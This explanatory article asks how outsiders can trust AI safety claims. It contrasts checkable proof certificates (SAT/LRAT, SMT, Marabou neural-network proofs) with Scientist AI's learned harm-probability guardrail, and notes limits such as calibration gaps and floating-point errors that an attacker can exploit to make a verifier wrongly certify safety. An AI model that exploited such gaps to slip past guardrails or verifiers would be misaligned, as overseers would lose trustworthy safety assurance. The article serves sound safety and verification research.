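# Checking a proof certificate versus trusting a learned probability estimate

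## What is an outsider asked to believe?

Proof certificates and learned probability estimates are two kinds of support for a claim that an AI system is safe. A proof certificate is a written record of reasoning, detailed enough for a computer program to check that the conclusion follows from the premises. A learned probability estimate is a trained neural network's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that some action will cause harm. Researchers have proposed both for AI systems that work where a mistake could do great harm. Many of the people who must rely on such a claim are outsiders, meaning that they did not build the system and have no particular reason to believe those who did. They include regulators, auditors and members of the public.

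An AI system proposes an action, its builder states that the probability of harm is below some limit, and an outsider decides whether to accept that statement. Suppose the system designs DNA sequences for medical research and proposes that a laboratory synthesise one. The sequence might lead to a drug, but it might also help someone make a pathogen, and the builder puts the chance of that below 1%. (A real limit would be far stricter, but 1% keeps the arithmetic simple.) What should the builder provide along with the number?

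Outsiders are usually asked to trust test results, but these provide limited assurance. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening. Its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Conditions could change if human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. For a DNA sequence that nobody has ever made, there are no test results at all.

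### A derivation that others can check

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of methods called "guaranteed safe AI", all built from three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions lead to outcomes; in the DNA case it would relate molecular structure to disease. The specification is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier produces the guarantee, ideally an auditable proof certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Such a proof covers only the model, so it doesn't establish how the real laboratory or human cells will behave.

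In the formal definition, π is the system's policy, the rule that turns its past observations and actions into its next action, and m is the world model. The specification is a function ψ that assigns each pair a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system qualifies if the verifier's result lies in a permissible set. For the DNA sequence, ψ(π, m) could be the probability, according to m, that the policy leads to a harmful synthesis, and the permissible set would run from 0 to 0.01. The model need not assign a single probability to each outcome. If the builder cannot predict how people will behave, m can contain a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must then establish the result for every one of them.

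A certificate for such a claim may be enormous, and an AI system may well have written it, but checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues compare finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, and checking it to confirming that the thing in one's hand is a needle. They hold that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for the checking. This program, called the checker, accepts or rejects the certificate. An outsider who distrusts the builder can run a checker from another source on their own machine, without understanding the proof or the AI system. They must still trust the checker, the hardware it runs on, and the formal statement that stands in for the real system. These are part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to establish its claim.

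A proof can be about a probability, so it doesn't require certainty about the outcome. From a world model that includes chance events, one can derive step by step that the probability of harm is at most 0.7%, and a checker can go through those steps as it would for a theorem in geometry. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10 and put any sound upper bound on the probability of failure at level 9. A proof that failure cannot happen is the case in which the bound is 0. An estimate can be extremely confident, say 0.0001%, with no derivation behind it. The difference that matters to an outsider is whether there is a derivation that others can check.

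### A probability from a trained network

The other kind of support comes from Scientist AI, a design that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues are developing at the research organisation LawZero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) describes it as an AI system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. One proposed use is as a guardrail on AI systems that do act. The guardrail estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

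LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the mechanism with a toy example. The system's central network, the Predictor, takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. For example, it might return 0.05 for "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030." Suppose a user enters the statement that a certain procedure will yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor returns 55%. Before the user sees that figure, the surrounding program has the Predictor estimate the probability of harm if the figure is released and if nothing is released. In the example, the probability of harm from release is 30%, which is much too high, so the user receives a symbol meaning "no prediction" instead.

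In principle, a figure like that 30% comes from Bayes' rule. A Bayesian reasoner considers many theories, each a candidate world model. Every theory has a prior, which is its weight before the data come in, and a likelihood, which is the probability it gives to the observed data. Its posterior is the product of the two, rescaled so that the posteriors of all the theories add up to 1. In Scientist AI, shorter theories have higher priors. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024.

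Two theories about the DNA sequence, with invented numbers, are enough to show the rule at work.

| | Theory A: inert in human cells | Theory B: active in human cells |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood of the laboratory results | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.018 | 0.006 |
| Posterior | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Probability of harm if the theory is true | 0.001 | 0.2 |

Averaging the last row, weighted by the posterior, gives an overall probability of harm of 0.75 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.2, or about 5%. That is over the limit, so the guardrail blocks the synthesis. Using only the better-supported theory would have given 0.1%, and the guardrail would have allowed the synthesis. Bengio and colleagues count averaging over theories as a safety advantage of the Bayesian approach, because ordinary training methods often produce a network that relies on one explanation when the data support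 several.

With two theories, anyone can redo that sum by hand, so a Bayesian probability of harm is about as easy to check as a proof. But there are far too many possible theories about the world to list, let alone sum over, so Bengio and colleagues plan to train a neural network to approximate the answer. This learned estimator is meant to approach the exact posterior, the value that Bayes' rule gives for the stated prior and dataset. They argue that it gets closer with more training computation, but at any finite stage it may have missed some good theories altogether. They compare the search to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, and acknowledge that there is no guarantee of finding every one.

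The two programmes overlap. Bengio is also a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and its definition is wide enough to include an estimated bound on harm that converges only as computation grows. Still, Dalrymple and colleagues hold that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, and methods that offer only convergence in the limit are at levels 6 and 7. An outsider has to judge today's network, with whatever training it has had.

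Suppose that network outputs 0.8% for the DNA sequence. The outsider can run it again and get the same number. This confirms that the builder reported the output honestly, but it is no evidence that 0.8% is close to the exact posterior. The outsider also has no argument to check step by step, only a very long series of arithmetic operations on trained weights. An explanation in words does not fully solve this problem. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) would let the system return the statements it used along the way, but the Predictor also supplies the probabilities of those statements.

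*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, compares the design to a proof system. The generator, which proposes hypotheses and arguments, is the powerful but untrusted prover, and the estimator is the limited but trustworthy verifier. The division of labour is similar, but it is less clear why people should trust the estimator as they would a verifier. People can trust a proof checker because it is short enough to read and can be far less capable than whatever wrote the proof. A guardrail network is too large to read, and Bengio and colleagues require it to be at least as cognitively capable as the AI system it guards. Trust in it therefore has to rest on how its builders trained it, which an outsider cannot see in the output.

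### Three questions for either kind of claim

Given either a proof certificate or a learned probability estimate, an outsider can ask whether the builder calculated correctly, whether the premises are true, and whether the conclusion concerns the harm that matters. A good answer to one question does little to answer the others.

Running the checker on a certificate settles whether the reasoning is correct, provided the trusted base is sound. For a learned estimator, "correct" would mean close to the exact posterior, which nobody can compute in realistic cases. The outsider can instead check the estimator's record for calibration, which is how well its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. If it is well calibrated, about 10% of the actions to which it assigns a 10% probability of harm turn out to be harmful. Good calibration is desirable, but it doesn't guarantee that an estimator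 is useful. If one sequence in 200 is dangerous, a network that outputs 0.5% for every sequence is perfectly calibrated, yet with a 1% limit it never blocks anything.

Coverage is the corresponding idea for ranges. An estimator may give a credible region, a range that is supposed to contain the true value with a stated probability, and coverage is how often it does. Bengio and colleagues suggest that guardrails put an interval around each estimated probability of harm and use a more conservative threshold when the estimate is uncertain. If a range advertised at 95% contains the true value only 70% of the time, the guardrail will be less cautious than intended. Cautious methods can underestimate harm even in simple settings. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) describes a toy environment in which a guardrail used the highest probability of harm among a selected set of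 theories. Under some settings, its estimate was usually too low for actions whose true probability of harm was one half.

Even a flawless proof doesn't show that the world model it relies on is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to discount for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then a specification with a valid proof deserves a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1%, that is about 90% for a hundred steps and about 37% for a thousand. Someone has to supply ε, because no checker can. But the approach does make the premises open to inspection. In other safety-critical industries, a developer must state every assumption behind a claimed level of risk so that a regulator can object to the ones it finds unacceptable, and Dalrymple and colleagues want the same for AI.

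A posterior also has premises: the prior, the data and the range of theories under consideration. Bengio and colleagues state in their 2026 safety argument that the posterior can be mistaken, and that they argue for safety relative to the posterior, not to the truth. The table above shows how this could happen. If the real danger is that the sequence recombines with a common virus, and neither theory allows for that, then the 5% is calculated correctly but leaves out the real danger.

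Finally, an outsider has to believe that the specification captures the harm it is meant to prevent. In the DNA case, it might be a list of known pathogens that the system must not help anyone make. A proof of compliance could then be valid even if the system let a newly designed pathogen through. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such stand-ins for harm may match people's judgements well in normal situations but stop matching them once a capable system optimises for the stand-in. In an appendix, they sketch a general definition, under which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default level of utility and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. They call this just a starting point, and whoever uses it has to choose the default.

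A learned estimator does not need a formal definition. The guardrail question that Fornasiere and colleagues suggest, "Will taking this action cause harm to humans?", is in plain English. But what the network has learned to associate with the word "harm" is as hard to inspect as the rest of the calculation. Dalrymple and colleagues rate specifications on a scale from 0 to 7, and they put those that a black-box AI system interprets from natural language at level 2. A plain-English question also still needs a default. The guardrail that LawZero describes compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. If harm from the toxin were 30% likely whether or not the user got the answer, the difference would be zero and the guardrail would release the answer.

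## How can a small program check a solver's proof?

A checker can be small because it doesn't have to search for the proof. The certificate leaves out most of the solver's dead ends, and for each remaining step, the checker only tests whether one of a few fixed rules allows it.

SAT solvers are the most developed example. A SAT (short for "satisfiability") solver decides whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. To rule out a fault in a chip, an engineer can run a solver on a formula that is satisfiable exactly if the fault can occur. If the solver answers "satisfiable", it also prints the assignment, so anyone can substitute the values and check that the formula is true. This check isn't available for an "unsatisfiable" answer, because the solver has no assignment to print.

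Safety claims usually need the answer "unsatisfiable", because they assert that no fault, attack or violation exists. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) found defects that made several solvers, including the widely used z3, report "unsatisfiable" incorrectly.

### Trusting the checker instead of the prover

A solver can output a certificate, a proof that a small program can check. The idea of pairing an untrusted prover with a small checker goes back to the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn. In 1968 he conceived Automath, a language for writing mathematics in enough detail for a computer to check. Geuvers and Nederpelt (2022), in *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath*, call Automath the first theorem prover.

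A proof assistant, which is a program that helps people write formal proofs, meets the de Bruijn criterion if it stores the complete low-level proof so that a small independent program can check it. Sceptics can even write this checker themselves, as Paulson (2022) explains in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*. The checker must be simple, because otherwise they would need a second tool to check it and a third to check the second. Barendregt (2007) gives the same reason in *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry* for why the last tool in such a chain has to be basic.

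Complete proofs take up a lot of memory, though. The computer scientist Robin Milner ran into this problem in 1972 with his proof assistant Stanford LCF, on a shared machine that could address little more than a megabyte. According to Paulson, Milner designed the next system, Edinburgh LCF, to carry out each proof step and then discard it, keeping only the theorem. Only one small part of the program, the kernel, can create a theorem, and only by applying the rules of the logic. All other code has to go through the kernel, so a mistake elsewhere cannot produce a false theorem. Isabelle, a proof assistant still in wide use, works this way. An outsider can rerun someone's proofs on their own copy of such a system, but they have to rely on its kernel, including any bugs in it, because there is no certificate for another program to check.

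In proof-carrying code, a machine-language program from a stranger arrives with a proof that it obeys a safety rule. Appel, Michael and colleagues point out in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* that the recipient then needs to trust only the logic, the safety rule and the proof checker.

### A proof in two lines

SAT solvers work on formulas in a standard form. A literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause is a list of literals joined by "or". The formula is a list of clauses, all of which must be true at once. With ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", here is an unsatisfiable formula with two variables:

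1. a ∨ b
2. a ∨ ¬b
3. ¬a ∨ b
4. ¬a ∨ ¬b

There are only four possible assignments, and each makes one of the clauses false. A formula with 300 variables has more assignments than there are atoms in the observable universe, so a program cannot try them all.

Solvers and checkers rely instead on unit propagation. If all but one of a clause's literals are false, the remaining one must be true. Making it true may leave another clause with only one literal that can be true. The process repeats until nothing more follows or it reaches a conflict, which is a clause whose literals are all false.

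A checker can use unit propagation as a simple test of whether a new clause follows from the existing ones. It assumes that every literal in the new clause is false and then propagates. If it reaches a conflict, no assignment can satisfy the existing clauses while making the new one false, so the new clause is safe to add. This test is called reverse unit propagation, or RUP. A proof of unsatisfiability is a series of such additions that ends with the empty clause, which has no literals and so cannot be true.

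For the four clauses above, two additions are enough, as Philipp shows with the same example. In the LRAT format, with 1 standing for a and 2 for b, the whole proof is:

```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

Each line gives the new clause's number, its literals and a 0, then the hints and a final 0. The hints are the numbers of the clauses to use, in order. The first line adds the clause a as clause 5, with clauses 1 and 2 as hints. The next line adds the empty clause, with clauses 5, 3 and 4 as hints.

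| Proof line | What the checker does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Add a | Assume that a is false | |
| | Read clause 1, a ∨ b | b must be true |
| | Read clause 2, a ∨ ¬b | Both literals are false: accept a as clause 5 |
| Add the empty clause | Assume nothing, as there are no literals | |
| | Read clause 5, a | a must be true |
| | Read clause 3, ¬a ∨ b | b must be true |
| | Read clause 4, ¬a ∨ ¬b | Both literals are false: accept the empty clause |

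Removing clause 4 makes the formula satisfiable, because setting both a and b to true satisfies the other three clauses. A faulty solver might still write a proof, with 5 and 3 as the hints for its last line. The checker would accept clause 5 as before. On the last line it would find that a and b must both be true, run out of hints without reaching a conflict, and reject the proof. No other hints would help, because the assignment that satisfies the formula also satisfies every clause that RUP allows. An outsider therefore doesn't need to trust the certificate, because a mistake in it can make the checker reject a true claim but never accept a false one.

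### What the hints save

Solvers originally left the hints out. DRAT, for years the standard format, records only which clauses the solver added and deleted. In DRAT, the proof above would consist of the clause a followed by the empty clause, and the checker would have to work out that clauses 1 and 2 justify the first addition. This is easy with four clauses, but in a large formula a single addition can require thousands of propagations, according to *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016). Checkers need special data structures to avoid scanning the formula again for each propagation. Leaving out the hints therefore makes the checker slower and more complicated. The complexity is the bigger problem, because people are supposed to trust the checker for its simplicity.

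LRAT solves both problems by moving the search out of the checker. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues had a solver write an ordinary DRAT proof. A fast but unverified program, DRAT-trim, then found the hints and wrote the LRAT version, so the final checker only had to follow them. Nobody has to trust DRAT-trim, because a wrong hint fails the check. In 2016, LRAT's designers expected that writing LRAT directly would slow solvers down considerably, but the solver CaDiCaL now writes it directly. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) reports that, with CaDiCaL, checking LRAT proofs has become faster than solving.

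Deletions keep a long proof from filling the checker's memory. Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, examined a 491-gigabyte certificate in which at most 0.2% of all the clauses added were in use at any moment. Deleting a clause is always safe in a proof of unsatisfiability, because removing a constraint cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

Both formats also allow additions that do not follow from the formula, which solvers need to exploit symmetry. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) had to show that no division of certain numbers into two parts met their conditions. Because the two parts were interchangeable, the researchers could put 2,520 in the first part and ignore the mirror-image cases. The formula does not imply that 2,520 belongs there, but if there is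 any solution, then there is one with 2,520 in the first part.

The rule that permits such additions is called RAT, for "resolution asymmetric tautology". To add a clause C, the solver picks one of its literals, l. For every existing clause D that contains ¬l, the checker joins C to the rest of D and tests the combined clause by RUP. If all the tests succeed, C is safe to add. If an assignment satisfies the old formula but makes C false, switching l to true makes C true and can make false only clauses that contain ¬l. The tests guarantee that each of those clauses has another true literal. Breaking a symmetry usually takes a series of RAT steps with some auxiliary variables. RAT preserves whether a solution exists but can change how many there are, so certificates for solution counts need different rules.

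### Checkers with proofs of their own

Because following hints is simple, researchers can prove that an LRAT checker is correct. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues did this in two proof assistants, Coq and ACL2. They proved that whenever the Coq checker accepts a certificate for a formula, that formula is unsatisfiable. A checker's speed still depends heavily on its design. On the same proof of 68,667 added clauses, the Coq checker took 8 minutes and 25 seconds, and the ACL2 checker took less than 9 seconds.

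A correct algorithm can still become a faulty program, because errors can enter when a tool translates it into ordinary code, when programmers add routines for reading files, or when a compiler produces the machine code. Tan, Heule and Myreen (2023), in *Verified Propagation Redundancy and Compositional UNSAT Checking in CakeML*, addressed this problem for a checker called cake_lpr. They proved that if its machine code prints "s VERIFIED UNSAT", the input file contains an unsatisfiable formula. This guarantee holds as long as the hardware and operating system behave as the proof assumes, though the program may still run out of memory and give no answer. The organisers of the 2020 SAT Competition used cake_lpr to check proofs.

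This degree of assurance takes little computing time. In one of Tan and colleagues' tests, a solver needed almost exactly an hour to prove that dominoes cannot cover a 100-by-100 chessboard with two corners missing. The proof had about 9.5 million steps. An unverified checker checked it in 9 seconds. The verified checker, cake_lpr, took 44 seconds, which is still about 80 times faster than the solver.

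Szeider compared several checkers with lrat-catcher, a tool that turns an LRAT certificate into a theorem in the proof assistant Lean. The theorem can serve as a step in a larger proof, unlike the verdict an ordinary checker prints. The table gives the processor time each program used.

| Program | Correctness proof? | Output | 276 MB certificate | 58.7 GB certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lrat-check | No | Verdict | 2.8 seconds | 11 minutes |
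| lrat_isa | Yes | Verdict | 0.7 seconds | no figure |
| cake_lpr | Yes, down to machine code | Verdict | 8.3 seconds | 43 minutes |
| lrat-catcher | Yes | Lean theorem | 13.1 seconds | 52 minutes |

The lrat_isa figure is for a more compact, binary version of the certificate. The solver took almost five hours to produce the 58.7-gigabyte certificate. When lrat-catcher checked it while the solver ran, the two programs together took 18% longer than the solver alone.

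AI systems can now write verified checkers as well. Philipp had AI agents build an LRAT checker in Rust and verify it with Verus, a tool for proving that Rust programs meet their specifications. On one processor thread it was as fast as the fastest unverified checker, and on eight threads it took 38% of that checker's time. It was about eight times faster than cake_lpr, but its users have to trust the Rust compiler, whereas cake_lpr's proof removes the need to trust a compiler. Philipp ran these tests on one laptop that was also doing other work, so the ratios are only rough.

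### Numbers, functions and hundreds of rules

Most claims about software or physical systems involve more than true-or-false variables. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers extend SAT to numbers, functions and data structures. Inside an SMT solver, a SAT solver treats x > 0 and x < 0 as unrelated variables, so it could make both true. A separate component that handles arithmetic prevents this by adding the clause ¬(x > 0) ∨ ¬(x < 0), called a theory lemma. The lemma holds because of what the symbols mean and doesn't follow from the formula by propositional logic, so the certificate has to justify it separately.

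Philipp gives a small example with the three assumptions a = b, p(a) and ¬p(b). The SAT solver treats these as three unrelated variables, so it can easily satisfy the formula. It lacks the rule that equal inputs give equal results. This rule justifies the lemma that either a ≠ b, or p(a) and p(b) have the same truth value. From the lemma, a = b and p(a), unit propagation derives p(b), which contradicts the last assumption. The complete certificate has eight steps, and only one uses the rule about equal inputs. Each theory needs its own kind of justification. For linear inequalities, it is a list of multipliers called a Farkas certificate.

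Before the search starts, an SMT solver also rewrites its input. It may replace x + x with 2x, give a name to a complicated expression, or apply a statement about all numbers to one particular number. A certificate that leaves out these changes proves something only about the rewritten formula.

Unlike SAT, SMT never settled on one certificate format, because developers wanted to record the steps their own solvers took and disagreed about how much detail to include. More detail makes a certificate easier to check but creates more work for the solver's developers. LFSC defines the proof rules themselves in a general logical language, so one checker can handle different sets of rules. Alethe provides a common set of rules for several solvers and allows fairly coarse steps, which the checker Carcara can expand into finer ones. The solver cvc5 also has its own format, CPC, which closely follows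 its internal reasoning.

*Lean-SMT* (2025) describes a tool that translates CPC certificates into Lean proofs, step by step, and submits the result to Lean's kernel. The tool supported around 200 of cvc5's proof rules, or roughly 30%, which implies a total of more than 600. For 163 of the supported rules, its developers had proved a matching theorem in Lean in advance. If the tool cannot translate a step, it leaves that step for the user to prove. This cannot produce a false theorem, but it may leave the user with a lot of work.

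Tests of *crush* (2026), a newer Lean tool, show how often solvers fail to produce a usable record. The tests used verification conditions, the logical statements that must hold for a program to be correct. Replaying cvc5's Alethe certificates produced complete Lean proofs for only 241 of them. Another 431 failed because cvc5 could establish the result but doesn't fully support writing the proof in Alethe. *crush* then used a fallback in which the solver's answer only guides a new search for a proof in Lean. Together the two methods proved 693 conditions, compared with 431 for Lean-SMT. The fallback has to find part of the proof again, so it loses the advantage that checking a proof is easier than finding one.

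Complete coverage is possible when the same people control the solver's output and the checker. Philipp extended z3 to write certificates for the queries that Verus generates when it verifies a program. Where z3 cannot justify a step, it writes an explicit hole, and any proof that depends on a hole fails. Verified checkers accepted the certificates for all 3,726 queries from 20 software packages. Checking the certificates and the last stage of Verus's translation took 1,345 seconds, compared with 1,405 seconds for Verus to verify the packages. The relative times varied widely between packages. For the package with the most queries, verification took 75 seconds and checking took 545.

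Philipp designed the format for this kind of code and warns that the results do not predict how well it would cover other Verus programs. The results still suggest that re-checking everyday verification takes roughly as much work as the original verification, and sometimes several times as much. SAT proofs of hard mathematical problems are even more demanding to check.

### Proofs too big to send

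Heule and colleagues studied Pythagorean triples, whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. They showed that one can split the numbers from 1 to 7,824 into two groups, neither containing a complete triple, but that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. A computer can check such a split of the first 7,824 numbers in a second, but the proof that none exists for the first 7,825 took up almost 200 terabytes.

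The year after, *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) settled how far the whole numbers from 1 can be coloured with five colours so that a, b and c never all have the same colour if a + b = c. The limit is 160. Heule put the proof at two petabytes, or 2,000 terabytes. Compressed, it took up 0.88 petabytes as DRAT and 2.18 petabytes as LRAT. Compression had shrunk the DRAT files to about 45% of their original size, so the uncompressed DRAT proof was about ten times as large as the one for Pythagorean triples.

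| | Pythagorean triples | Schur number five |
|---|---|---|
| Proof size | almost 200 TB (DRAT) | 2,180 TB (compressed LRAT) |
| Processor time to find the proof | 4 years | 14 years |
| Processor time to check it | 1.8 years | 36 years |

Checking the Schur proof took 36 years of computing time, about two and a half times as long as finding it. Producing the LRAT version with its hints took 20.5 of those years, and running the verified checker took 15.6. A builder could produce the hints, but an outsider would still need more computing time to run the checker than the original search took.

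Both proofs consisted of millions of separate cases, so a large cluster could work on many of them at once. But the checker had to cover every case, because an unchecked one might contain a colouring that the proof is supposed to rule out.

An outsider also has to obtain the proof. The one for Pythagorean triples filled 14 terabytes after heavy compression, so Heule and colleagues published 68 gigabytes of instructions for regenerating it. Regenerating the proof takes about 13,000 hours of processor time and checking it takes another 16,000, compared with 35,000 to find it. A sceptic who followed the instructions would save only about a sixth of the work, but the main benefit is that they would no longer have to trust the solver. According to Szeider, the link to the archive no longer worked by August 2026.

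Szeider avoided the storage problem by checking each certificate as the solver produced it, without saving it to disk. lrat-catcher processed 174 terabytes of certificates this way for the theorem that any 30 points in the plane, no three on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with no other points inside. Szeider does not claim the complete theorem in Lean, because an early version of the tool made the partial results logically incompatible. In a sample of the cases, checking used about a quarter as much processor time as solving. An outsider who wants to check the result has to run the solver again, but still doesn't have to trust it.

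### Short claims with long proofs

Checking time is modest only relative to the certificate's length, and a very short formula can require a very long certificate. Tan and colleagues found that cake_lpr's checking time grew almost in proportion to the size of the proof, up to about ten million steps. A DRAT checker, which has to search for its own hints, can in the worst case need time that grows with the cube of the proof's length.

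The standard example is the pigeonhole principle, by which ten pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only nine holes. The usual SAT version has 415 clauses, but Szeider's certificate for it is 63 megabytes. Resolution, the basic rule for combining two clauses into a new one, can derive the clause added by any RUP step, but resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle grow exponentially with the number of pigeons. A solver limited to such proofs will soon reach a number of pigeons for which no computer could write or check the certificate.

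Stronger rules can make these proofs much shorter. Tan and colleagues' checker, cake_lpr, also accepts a generalisation of RAT called propagation redundancy, which allows short proofs of the pigeonhole principle. For a version with 50 holes, cake_lpr took 88 seconds to check such a proof. After conversion to LRAT, the same proof took 4,697 seconds, more than 50 times as long. The proof format can therefore affect checking time far more than the checker's speed does.

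Probably no proof format gives every unsatisfiable formula a short proof, meaning one whose length is at most some fixed power of the formula's length. If one did, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. A builder can therefore promise an outsider a small checker before the work begins, but usually not a small certificate.

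## Can a neural network verifier supply a proof?

At least one neural network verifier can produce proofs that a separate program can check, but so far only for networks far smaller than a language model. A verifier takes a trained network, a region of possible inputs and a property that the outputs should have, and decides whether any input in the region makes the network violate the property. For example, the network might classify handwritten digits, and the region might contain every image that differs from a certain picture of a 7 by at most 2% in each pixel. The property would be that the network still outputs 7.

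As with SAT solvers, only one of the two answers is easy to check. "Satisfiable" means that some input violates the property, and the verifier returns that input as a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. "Unsatisfiable" means that no input in the region being checked violates the property, and that region contains far too many images to test one by one.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that verifiers are usually too complex to prove correct. So here too, the practical solution is for the verifier to produce a proof that a small checker can check.

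### Splitting a network into linear cases

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is simple. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds up the results. The difficulty comes from the activation function the unit then applies to this sum. A common one is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with 0. A unit is active if its sum is positive and inactive otherwise. Once we fix which units are active, the whole network becomes linear, and efficient methods exist for solving systems of linear inequalities.

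For example, a network might take a single input x between −1 and 1 and output y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). At least one of the two terms is always 0, so y is the absolute value of x and cannot exceed 1. To prove that y stays below 1.5, the verifier has to rule out y ≥ 1.5. If it uses only the fact that each term lies between 0 and 1, it can show only that y is at most 2, which isn't enough. So it splits the problem according to the sign of x.

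| | Case x ≥ 0 | Case x ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the network | y = x | y = −x |
| Inequalities | 1.5 ≤ y, y ≤ x, x ≤ 1 | 1.5 ≤ y, y ≤ −x, −x ≤ 1 |
| Their sum | 1.5 + y + x ≤ y + x + 1 | 1.5 + y − x ≤ y − x + 1 |
| After cancelling | 0 ≤ −0.5 | 0 ≤ −0.5 |

Both cases lead to a contradiction and there is no third case, so no counterexample exists.

Farkas's lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that a contradiction of this kind exists whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution. One can multiply each inequality by a nonnegative number and add the results to get a false statement such as 0 ≤ −0.5. The list of multipliers is called a Farkas vector. Here every multiplier is 1, but for a real network the verifier has to search for the multipliers.

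The system can be written as Av ≤ b, where v lists the variables and each row of the matrix A contains the coefficients of one inequality. A Farkas vector λ must satisfy λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives these three conditions as everything the checker has to check. The first ensures that no multiplication reverses an inequality. The second makes all the variables cancel, and the third makes the remaining statement, 0 ≤ λᵀb, false. In the case x ≥ 0, the right-hand sides are −1.5, 0 and 1, which add up to −0.5.

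An incorrect claim fails this test. If the query were y ≥ 0.9, the same multipliers would give 0 ≤ 0.1, which is true, so the checker would reject the proof. No other multipliers would work either, because x = 1 is a counterexample.

### Marabou's proof trees

In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues extended the Marabou verifier to write such proofs, and knew of no earlier verifier that could. Each proof is a tree whose root contains the original query. Each branching splits the problem on one ReLU unit, and each leaf contains a Farkas vector for its case. The checker confirms at every branching that the two branches are the active and inactive states of a unit in the network. At every leaf, it multiplies the constraints by the vector's entries, adds them and confirms that the result is a contradiction.

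Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could in principle have 2³⁰⁰ cases. Verifiers avoid most splits by first narrowing the range of each variable, which often shows that a unit is always active or always inactive. Some of these narrower ranges follow from the linear equations, and a Farkas vector can justify them. Others depend on how ReLU works. The proof records those as lemmas, each with the rule it applies and a Farkas vector for the bound it starts from. The checker has a fixed list of permitted rules and rejects any lemma that doesn't fit one.

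The small example also needs such a lemma, which the table omits. Marabou splits on one unit at a time. Assuming that the first unit is active gives x ≥ 0 and ReLU(x) = x, but does not by itself give the second unit's output. A linear step gives −x ≤ 0. The lemma that a ReLU unit outputs 0 when its input is not positive then gives ReLU(−x) = 0, so y = x.

Isac and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a set of networks for airborne collision avoidance. They checked four properties on each of 45 networks, and Marabou reported that no counterexample existed for 113 of the 180 queries. Together, the proofs for those 113 queries had over 1.46 million leaves, or about 13,000 each. Writing the proofs added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average, and checking them took 66.5% less time on average than solving the queries.

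The checker rejected 77 leaves, from 16 of the 113 queries, because their Farkas vectors did not produce a contradiction. The researchers suspected numerical problems in Marabou. They gave the 77 cases to the SMT solver cvc5, which found each unsatisfiable in less than 20 seconds. Marabou's answers therefore appear to have been correct, but 16 of its certificates were defective. An outsider would have to trust cvc5's results on the failed leaves unless cvc5 also produced proofs for them, which Isac and colleagues suggest inserting into the tree.

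Marabou simplifies each query before it begins to record a proof, so the certificates also did not cover that step. A mistake there could result in a valid proof about the wrong query.

### Rounding errors in the verifier, the checker and the network

Verifiers normally use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so the computer rounds the result of almost every operation. If the exact sum at a leaf is 0 ≤ 0.0000001, which is true, the case may contain a counterexample. But a tiny rounding error could change the sum to 0 ≤ −0.0000001, which is false, and the verifier would wrongly rule the case out.

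Errors like this have made verifiers declare networks safe when counterexamples existed. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) cites Jia and Rinard (2020), who used numerical error to refute claims that networks were robust. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) warns that an attacker can exploit such errors.

A separate checker reduces this risk but doesn't remove it if the checker also rounds. Marabou's original checker was a C++ program that used floating-point numbers. It avoided division, which made it more stable than the verifier, but its developers had not proved it correct. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2023) describes a rewrite in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The new checker avoids rounding by using exact arithmetic.

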